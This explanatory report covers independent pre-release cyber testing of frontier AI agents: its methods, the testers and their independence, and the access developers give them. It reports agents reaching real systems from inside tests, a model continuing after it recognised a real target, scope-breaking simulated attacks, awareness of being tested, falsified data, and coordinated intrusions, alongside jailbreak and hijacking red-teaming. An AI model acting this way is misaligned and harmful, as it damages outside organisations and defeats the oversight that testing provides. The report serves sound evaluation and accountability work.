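# Independent security testing of frontier AI agents and their evaluation environments before release

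## What is tested before an AI agent is released, and why by outsiders?

In independent security testing, a developer lets outside organisations examine a frontier AI agent before its release, mainly to learn what it could do in a cyberattack. Frontier agents are the most capable AI models, given tools such as a command line or a browser so that they can act over many steps. The outside testers are government institutes, security companies and nonprofits. They run agents against practice targets, check whether the agents keep to their instructions, and try to get past the protections the developer has added. In 2026 several agents reached real computer systems from inside such tests, so the test environments now need to be tested as well.

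### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software, called an agent harness or scaffold, passes the model's requests to tools, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the job is done or a limit is reached. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its harness together.

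The harness can make a large difference to how well a model performs. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, describes two rounds of the same hacking exercises. In the earlier round, AI assistance gave people no statistically significant benefit, and they almost never solved the harder exercises. RAND then gave the exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while a human did little more than clear hung processes. Newer models may explain part of that gap. But the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, also concluded from benchmark results that a well-engineered harness can matter as much as the model inside it. A test score therefore applies only to the model and harness tested together, and someone with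 a better harness may later get more out of the same model.

"Harness" can also mean an evaluation harness, which is the software, tools, monitoring and infrastructure that a tester uses to run, constrain, observe and score an agent. It normally includes a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from other systems. Anthropic's engineering guide defines an evaluation harness as something that runs, records and grades tests, and does not mention containment. *Securing AI testing environments* (ASD, 2026) includes the controls that constrain the agent in its definition. This wider definition is more useful for agents that can attack computers.

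### One test from set-up to score

The simplest cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a format from human hacking competitions. The player must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, software for running such tests, and AISI's *Tutorial* contains a harmless example.

The exercises come from picoCTF, a competition for students. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, the full version of the example, has 78 of them. First, the harness copies the files for one exercise into a Docker container, a sealed-off compartment of a computer that serves as the sandbox. The agent receives a short instruction to find a string, called the flag, in a given format. In one exercise, the agent is also told that it may read a certain file, which is where the flag is hidden. The agent can run shell commands and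 Python code inside the container. It reasons about the problem, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The tutorial's settings stop it after 30 messages and allow three submissions. A program scores the run by checking whether the submitted answer contains the flag.

Inspect also logs the run. A second model can read the transcript and look for refusals, signs that the agent recognised the test, or a misconfigured environment. This helps explain a score of zero, which can mean that the agent lacked the skill, declined to try, or was given a broken exercise. Anthropic warns that when frontier models fail a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

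Because a model's output varies, testers repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. At a success rate of 75%, an agent has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The first measure is usually the relevant one for attacks, since an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. The second is the relevant one for good conduct, since the agent should keep to its limits in every run. An agent that does so in 99% of runs has only about a 37% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row. Real test programmes are much larger than a hundred runs; the review in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity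 evaluations* (2026) covered 141,006.

A capture-the-flag task tests one or a few skills in isolation. An intrusion into a company requires many steps across many machines, so testers build cyber ranges to simulate one. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, arranged into an attack chain that starts once the intruder has some access. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* puts the work at about 20 hours for a human. Testers can measure how far along the chain an agent gets, so even a failed run yields information. Nobody defended the network, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

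### From forty exercises to company networks

AISI, an outside tester, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, before the February 2025 date Anthropic gives for the start of its own cyber evaluations. AISI began with questions in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks and then built cyber ranges. Anthropic started by running Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions.

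The early scores are now out of date. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed every task in Cybench. In June, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a US House subcommittee that models score so close to the maximum on many public cyber benchmarks that the benchmarks no longer distinguish between them (Meserole, 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*). AISI responded with a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a research company's network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. By December, two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

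### Four objects of testing

An outside tester may examine what the agent can do, how likely it is to go beyond the scope of its task, how strong its safeguards are, or how secure the evaluation harness is. It is easy to misread a result on one of these as a result on another.

A capability test measures what an agent can do when the tester orders an attack and supplies whatever the agent needs for it. A high score shows that the agent has the ability under those conditions, but not whether it would attack anything unasked or whether a customer could get the same help from the released product. A more capable agent can also do more damage if it strays from its task and has a better chance of finding a hole in its sandbox. A low score may reflect the tester's budget or harness as much as the model. AISI gave each range attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a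 model processes, and Mythos Preview was still improving when the budget ran out.

Propensity tests measure what an agent tends to do when it has the choice. The tester sets a scope, meaning the targets, actions and networks that the test permits, and looks for actions outside it. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI put the model through cyber exercises in which other language models simulated the whole scenario, so no real action took place. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted attacks outside its scope more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Such a result shows a tendency, but it cannot show that the attempts would have worked on a real target or got past the protections on the public version.

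A model may also do well in propensity tests because it recognises that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at AISI, placed four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. The better a model can tell the difference, the less reliably its behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in real use. Staying in scope also does not prevent misuse, because an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will attack a hospital if a malicious user tells it to and nothing else stops it.

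Cyber safeguards are the classifiers (separate programs that screen what goes in and out), refusals and monitoring that limit harmful use of a released model. Testers measure them by trying to get round them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, which are requests built to defeat a model's refusals, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past GPT-6 Astra's refusals, leaving classifiers and monitoring to catch it. Safeguards don't reduce the model's underlying ability, so how much a request that gets through matters depends on the model's measured capability.

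The newest thing to be tested is the harness, the environment in which an agent is evaluated. Testers need to know whether an agent can get out, whether anyone would notice, and whether operators could shut it down in time. A breach may reveal little about the agent's dispositions. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, it judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic has an interest in that reading, and its own account includes a model that continued after recognising that a target was real. A test without a breach on a secure harness also proves little about the agent, which may never have tried to escape.

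Harness faults can also distort the other measurements. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The capability result still stands, but it applies to a somewhat easier network than AISI had planned.

### Why capability tests run with safeguards off

An agent that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. If classifiers block half of an agent's commands, the tester learns about the classifiers and very little about the agent. Developers therefore grant reduced-safeguard access, in which some or all cyber safeguards are off, to measure what OpenAI (2026), in a notice on third-party cyber evaluations, calls "underlying capability". The developer needs this measurement to decide how strong the safeguards must be. A tester who measured only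 the protected product would also not know what an attacker gains by breaking the protection.

A model tested with "safeguards off" may still have some of them. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the classifiers and monitoring used on the public versions, but they kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Two results with safeguards off may therefore come from rather different systems, and neither was measured on the version ordinary customers get.

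A capability test is risky because it tells a model of unknown strength to attack and removes the software that would normally interrupt it. The only remaining protections for the rest of the internet are the harness and whatever restraint the model retains from its training. Anthropic writes that testing this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. ASD cautions testers against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

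Disconnecting the test environment from the internet is the obvious remedy, and it works for simple tasks, but it limits what can be tested. Inspect Evals dropped 22 of the 100 exercises in the picoCTF example because they need internet access. The limitation is greater for ranges, since human attackers download tools as they go. For that reason, AISI gave agents live internet access in a range evaluation in July 2026, and some of them went beyond the scope of the test.

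### What outsiders add

Developers run many of these tests themselves and publish the results at release in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The case for outsiders is partly practical. Anthropic says that its partners supply more varied environments and scenarios than it could build alone. Good ranges also take specialist knowledge. AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's security architecture. Irregular, another security company, ran GPT-6 Astra through three suites of tests. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that in one suite the agent works on real software and hardware. If the tester keeps its tasks private, the developer also cannot tune a model to them, even by accident.

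Outside testing also provides a check on the developer's own account. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI praised the model for "respecting task boundaries". Gooding contrasts this phrase with the scope violations in independent tests in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both accounts can be accurate, since a model may respect boundaries in one set of scenarios and cross them in another. But someone who read only the announcement would not have learned of the contrary evidence from AISI's simulations.

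Outside testing also creates more harnesses to secure and divides responsibility for each one. Anthropic traced its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, whose environment it was using. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but the machines they were working on were connected.

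## Who does the testing, and how independent are they?

Outside testers have different specialities and funders, but nearly all need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, even those that take no money from the developer.

### The testers

According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 in several fields that affect national security and public safety, including hacking. It has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of its expertise comes from industry. Satariano (2026), in *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in A.I*, describes a staff of OpenAI and Google alumni.

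The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the federal standards agency NIST. OpenAI and other companies let both institutes evaluate models before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, and they succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and will receive the attack data for its own tests. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could do without an invitation because anyone can download them. It found them easier to hijack than leading US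 models.

Irregular is the company that appears most often in accounts of pre-release cyber testing. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher, founded it in 2023. *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, an August 2026 New York Times article by Frenkel, reports that the company has roughly 45 employees in Tel Aviv and has raised about $80 million from venture capital firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have used it, and it also works for governments. A test lasts days or weeks. Irregular tells the model that it is in a safe environment, gives it a target and instructs it to attack. Sometimes the task is impossible, and Irregular scores the techniques the model tries. Afterwards, Irregular recommends safeguards to the developer.

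METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that mainly studies autonomy rather than hacking. It measures what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research, and more recently whether they might take actions that no human intended. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Updates* list pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also does security work, attacking the systems that developers use to monitor their own internal agents. One employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found new vulnerabilities in both systems.

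Apollo Research tests models' propensity for deception and sabotage. It tested GPT-6 Astra in six environments to see whether the model would misrepresent or conceal information that people would consider important.

Developers also recruit people to attack their systems, a practice known as red teaming. In July, Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026) presented Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts. OpenAI had four private red-team firms try to get past Astra's safeguards, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not name them.

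### From agreement to publication

Public documents on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show most stages of an engagement, although no single tester's account covers them all.

Testing begins with a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal teams required review and approval of METR's public post. METR discloses this at the top of the post, before any results.

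Testers also have to keep unreleased models confidential. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers on an evaluation can generate and see the model's output. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and the evaluators work in a secret copy of its code. These precautions also guard against attackers, since access to unreleased models makes a tester an attractive target. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

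Independence also depends on who decides what to test and what counts as a result. AISI wrote a new evaluation for Astra after models had attacked real open-source projects, and it added an existing set of tests on sabotage of safety research. Irregular used its own three suites. The four red-team firms had less say in what counted as a result. OpenAI rated each jailbreak first by how much help it unlocked that OpenAI's policies forbid, and then by how much it damaged the model's hacking ability. The second rating makes sense because a jailbreak that leaves the model incompetent is of little use to an attacker. OpenAI reports that the firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria, which OpenAI set itself.

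OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, which lacked the usual refusals. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent harness.

Testers can have little time with a model. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Given this awareness and the limited time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. AISI also had limited time and did not complete its planned agentic tests of whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving, so that part of its assessment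 relies on simpler tests in which the model did not act as an agent.

The developer usually sees the results before the public does. The red-team firms send OpenAI records of their attacks so that it can reproduce them and fix the weaknesses. METR used a more formal procedure in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which it tested models that the companies were using internally. It wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report. Some findings also go to third parties. Irregular, for example, is telling vendors about the new vulnerabilities that Astra found in their software.

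Ideally the tester would check the developer's fixes before release, but this does not always happen. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that external red-teaming confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak, but AISI could not properly test that version. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. This slightly overstates the case because external red-teamers were involved, though OpenAI ran those campaigns and reported the results itself.

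A developer may have the right to approve a tester's report before publication, or only a chance to correct mistakes. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the four-company pilot, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek approval, and made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. The companies' control over non-public evidence still affected the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that some supporting detail was omitted without a note in the text.

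Often the developer summarises the test results in its system card and the tester publishes a fuller account, which can include findings that the summary omits. OpenAI lists browsers among the targets that Astra attacked successfully in Irregular's tests, and adds that no attack succeeded against a fully hardened target. Irregular explains that it had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so the attack alone would not fully compromise a browser in its ordinary configuration. OpenAI's summary of the tests also leaves out Irregular's blunter overall judgement that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems".

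Besides testing Claude Opus 5.5 before release, METR reviews individual sections of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its risks are acceptable. This kind of review examines the developer's reasoning more closely than a test can, but METR did not publish its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 report until October and November.

### Five parts of independence

A tester needs more than financial independence. A developer that chooses the tests can steer them away from its system's weak points, and one that controls publication can withhold a bad result. Testers may also soften their criticism to stay on good terms with the developer, which can decline to invite them back.

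Judged on what they have made public, the types of tester compare roughly as follows.

| Tester | Money | Choice of tests | Control over publication | Freedom to criticise | Continued access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes (AISI, CAISI) | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Donation-funded nonprofit (METR) | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Commercial tester (Irregular) | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
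| Red-team firms that a developer engages | Low | Low | Low | Unknown | Low |

The government institutes do not need developers' money, and AISI has published unwelcome results, such as Astra's simulated attacks outside its scope. OpenAI included that finding in the system card. The institutes score lower on access because developers grant it largely voluntarily. In testimony to Congress, Meserole described developers' channels with CAISI as voluntary and asked for clearer rules on when information given to agencies might become public. Some results may never be published. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) reported in July that US agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models. But governments have influence that other testers lack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company restricted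 the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

METR's score for publication averages two arrangements, only one of which gave the developer a right of approval. Its score for freedom to criticise reflects its admission that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this dependence shaped the design of the pilot. One result was a "silent exit option" that let participating companies leave quietly. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company left, and the ones that stayed may be those with less to hide.

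Irregular works for the companies whose models it tests, which accounts for its low score on money. Neither its report on Astra nor OpenAI's system card states the fee or the contract terms. In the report, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". The praise may be fair, but suppliers also write this way about customers. However, Irregular publishes under its own name and did not play down the danger.

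The red-team firms score lowest because OpenAI set the criteria and reported the outcome, and readers do not know who the firms are. Microsoft's alliance has a similar weakness in principle, since Microsoft assembles the network that tests it. The table omits Apollo because the system card does not show who paid it or who had to approve its findings.

None of these testers controls its own access to unreleased models. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, but Apollo didn't have that access and had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. METR's list of publications includes no pre-release evaluation of Astra, and the main body of OpenAI's system card has no section on one. METR may have been busy or chosen other work, but having tested one model doesn't guarantee a published role in testing the next.

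### Can a tester be independent of the company that lets it in?

At a workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Chowdhury argued for third-party testing as the remedy. But the same concern applies to third parties that a developer pays or gives access to. A tester that expects to need access to the developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if the developer makes no threats.

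One response is for testers to take no payment from the developers they assess. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it accepts significant amounts of free model use from the companies. Donors have funded it so far, committing around $71 million over six months in 2026. But Barnes, METR's founder, points out that assessing developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers, so METR has to compete with them for staff. Philanthropy may not fund many organisations of this kind.

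A pooled fund could pay for more testers without making any of them depend on a particular developer for its fee. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to such a fund, with the Frontier Model Forum as its starting point. The Forum has already allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. But its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are all developers, so unless someone else chose the testers and the projects, testers would still depend on the industry as a whole.

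Government testing answers the objection about payment better than either of these, since developers don't pay for it. It does not solve the problem of access, as AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 showed. Governments may also have their own interests, such as the success of domestic AI companies. The institutes are not entirely separate from the other testers either, since AISI is one of METR's funders. That funding leaves METR independent of the companies but gives it a reason to avoid criticizing AISI.

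Another approach is to accept that some conflicts of interest will remain and have testers disclose them. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. The note at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol post is a good example. Readers who know that the developer approved a report can give it less weight, but they still cannot see what an uncensored version would have contained. Disclosing methods helps with this. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation's limits and repeat it where feasible. Cyber testers have good reason to withhold some technical details, because published tasks lose their value and details of unpatched vulnerabilities help attackers. Neither reason justifies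 withholding who paid, how long the tester had, or whether the developer could veto the report.

Developers tend to claim less for outside testing than its advocates do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) treats it as a complement to companies' internal assessments, which can confirm results, add expertise and provide "robust methodological independence" where appropriate. On this view, outside testers advise the developer, who makes the final decisions. Similarly, METR called its early work with companies "informal" in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* and noted that it did not yet have the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought third-party evaluators should have.

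The objection about payment seems right about the incentive but too narrow. METR takes no fee and still needed OpenAI's approval to publish, while Irregular works for OpenAI and published an uncomfortable conclusion. AISI's and Apollo's sections in the Astra system card also show that critical material can be published, but they are weaker evidence than they look because outsiders cannot count the findings that were left out. A guaranteed right to publish, and access that a developer could not withdraw after a bad result, would probably do more for independence than changing who pays.

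### Several laboratories, one tester

Irregular is the only outside organisation whose cyber capability results appear in the main body of the Astra system card. It also tested models for Anthropic and Meta. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, models from all three developers reached the internet from Irregular's environment and compromised outside organisations. The developers had decided separately to use an outside tester, but they were all exposed to Irregular's mistakes because they used the same one.

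Frenkel's New York Times account overstates Irregular's part by counting the attack on Hugging Face, a library of AI models and data, among Irregular's tests. OpenAI treats that attack as a failure of its own training and evaluation controls, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also separates it from the incidents in Irregular's environment. OpenAI had a separate incident at Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website.

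Irregular told Semafor that the cause was a misconfiguration and not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", and that it had no "current open issues". Lahav wrote in a blog post that Irregular had fixed the fault and that the models had done what the tests asked of them. Lahav also saw the models' decisions to go online as part of their fast-growing ability to find shortcuts. The developers' and Irregular's accounts may both be true, but neither party is neutral. The developers had reason to point to their supplier's mistake, and Irregular had reason to present it as simple and already fixed.

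Concentrating testing in a few firms has advantages. A firm that tests models from several laboratories can run the same tasks on all of them and learn faster than one that works with a single developer. OpenAI similarly argues for keeping the same red-team firms across several launches, because they come to know its policies and safeguards and improve their attacks. Good testers are also scarce, so a laboratory that avoided Irregular only because its rivals used it might get a worse test.

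The drawback is that errors and blind spots spread. If Irregular's suites fail to detect a skill, several developers may miss it together, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Irregular's policy changes also affect several developers at once. After the incidents, it cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process, according to Semafor's source. That was prudent, but it limits what several laboratories can learn from the firm in the meantime. Irregular also depends on the developers, because there are so few at the frontier that losing one as a customer would hurt.

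Government testing adds some diversity, but less than the number of organisations suggests, because government and private testers sometimes work together. Gray Swan tested Astra for OpenAI, and its public competition supplied the data for a joint paper with CAISI, AISI and several laboratories. Meserole asked Congress to support a broader range of evaluations, from automated benchmarks to exercises led by experts. More methods would help most if different organisations also designed and ran them. For now, the few existing testers are also helping to write the rules. OpenAI and Irregular are preparing a joint paper on how to contain and secure models during tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Both have recent experience of what goes wrong in tests, but they also have a stake in how others judge those failures.

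## What access must developers give?

How much outside testers can learn depends largely on the access the developer gives them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into the model, information about it, and time. They argue that better access reduces both false negatives (dangerous abilities that testers miss) and false positives (abilities that testers overestimate because they could not check a result). Agents are expensive to run and hard to interpret, so testers also need computing power and people to question, as well as permission to publish.

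| Access | What it makes possible | What remains unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| The version to be released | Results that apply to the product customers get | Whether late changes altered the model or its safeguards |
| Reduced-safeguard access | A measurement of underlying ability | Whether a failed task shows inability or refusal |
| The model's written reasoning | Evidence of why an agent acted | Whether it behaved well because it suspected a test |
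| Full transcripts and logs | A reconstruction of events and a count of how often they occur | Whether the cases a developer shared are typical |
| Computing budget and rate limits | Long runs and many repeats | Whether the agent or the budget reached its limit |
| Time before release | New tests, debugging and retests after a fix | Whether more effort would have found more |
| Facts about training and safeguards | Tests aimed at likely weak points | Whether the developer's own results agree |
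| Staff to question | Explanations of how the developer produced its data | What a dataset leaves out, and why |
| The right to publish | Scrutiny by others | Whether silence means a good result |

### The right model with the right safeguards

Testers often receive an earlier version of a model than customers do. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, and AISI could not properly test the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much in the last 20 business days before release that early results no longer apply. But waiting for the final version leaves less time for testing. A long test of an early version, followed by a short retest of the final one, would largely solve both problems if the developer held the release until the retest was over.

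Sometimes a tester gets no version of a model before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in 2026 without first giving it to AISI, the first time this had happened with a major model. Anthropic did not explain why. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US had reviewed them. In October, the UK's AI minister said that AISI would keep its early access, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). A tester that first sees a model at launch can still warn the public, but its findings come too late to affect the decision to release.

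Testers who use the public product can measure the wrong model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts and passed others to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened every time on the ProgramBench benchmark, so anyone who took the resulting score as Fable 5's would have underestimated the model.

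Safeguards can also obstruct people who are only reading records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour, using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. The model's cyber classifiers hindered this analysis until OpenAI provided a version without them.

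To test safeguards, testers need them switched on, and it helps if they can see how the safeguards work. The four firms that tried to jailbreak Astra used a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI acknowledges that this let them search for weak points far more systematically than ordinary customers could. Its internal red-teamers had access to even more information, including the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI does not state whether the outside firms saw those.

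The Astra system card also does not specify which version of the model Irregular tested for capabilities, how much time was allowed, or whether the safeguards were off. The last omission matters most because a score from a model with its safeguards on is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Reasoning, records and computing

AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning during simulated cyber exercises, so it knew that Astra often considered the limits of the task before breaking them and sometimes suspected it was in a simulation. From the actions alone, AISI could not have told whether Astra had misunderstood its scope or knowingly exceeded it.

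Reviewers need complete records because a developer's own search can miss incidents. Anthropic searched its evaluation runs in July and found three intrusions into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

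Testers need enough computing power for many runs, because rare misbehaviour may not show up in a few. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Apollo would have had about a 43% chance of missing this with 500 runs, and an 84% chance with 100. A tester who sees no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

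Developers ration computing partly through rate limits, which cap how much text a tester can process per minute. During the Hugging Face review, OpenAI raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits over six days. OpenAI estimates that one part of its own automated red-teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. OpenAI's sections on AISI, Apollo, Irregular and the four red-team firms don't include computing budgets, so readers cannot compare the total outside effort with OpenAI's own.

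### Time, information and the right to publish

Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and can find only the more obvious problems. Longer access lets them build tests for the particular model, fix those that don't work and repeat the rest. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In 2025, AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had three days with Astra, so its access seems to have improved little. The Astra system card does not list how many days AISI or Irregular had.

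Testers can use those days better if they know which safeguards a model has and how the developer ran its own tests, because they can then look for gaps in both. Developers can disclose this information in varying detail. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. Such a statement is quick to give and reveals no secrets, but METR could not check it. Full internal reports and transcripts would show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

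Testers also need to talk to the people who prepared the documents they receive, because documents are rarely clear on their own. METR's reviewers first worked with about 285 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. This sample would tend to leave out agents that saw the plan and declined to join. After the reviewers asked how OpenAI had built the dataset, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler test, whether an agent had used the message board on which the attack was planned. The reviewers also spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

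Testers' right to publish has depended on the developer. METR said in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, and that this was not true of any other report on its website at the time.

### The terms of two incident reviews

METR reviewed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic after the damage had occurred, but the terms of its reviews are more detailed than those of most pre-release tests. The OpenAI column is based on METR's report, and the Anthropic column is based on the company's announcements.

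| Term | Review at OpenAI | Review at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days on the premises, over three visits | Eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026 | Four incidents, with transcripts from outside their dates |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model involved | Sampling access to the relevant models |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, with raw reasoning | All transcripts promised in July; "wide-ranging access" in the signed agreement |
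| Staff | Nine researchers questioned in depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Payment | None, apart from free computing | Not stated |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Not stated |

The reviewers at OpenAI were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. They agreed to answer seven questions, six of them similar to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans for repair. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives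 the period under review as 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the reviewers back twice after they pointed out gaps in their data, and METR credits the company with being very forthcoming. The reviewers could also check part of what they received by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts captured a little over 90% of it, because many lacked small parts. A developer that wants outsiders to trust a dataset should allow this kind of check, because it is otherwise hard to test whether the data are complete.

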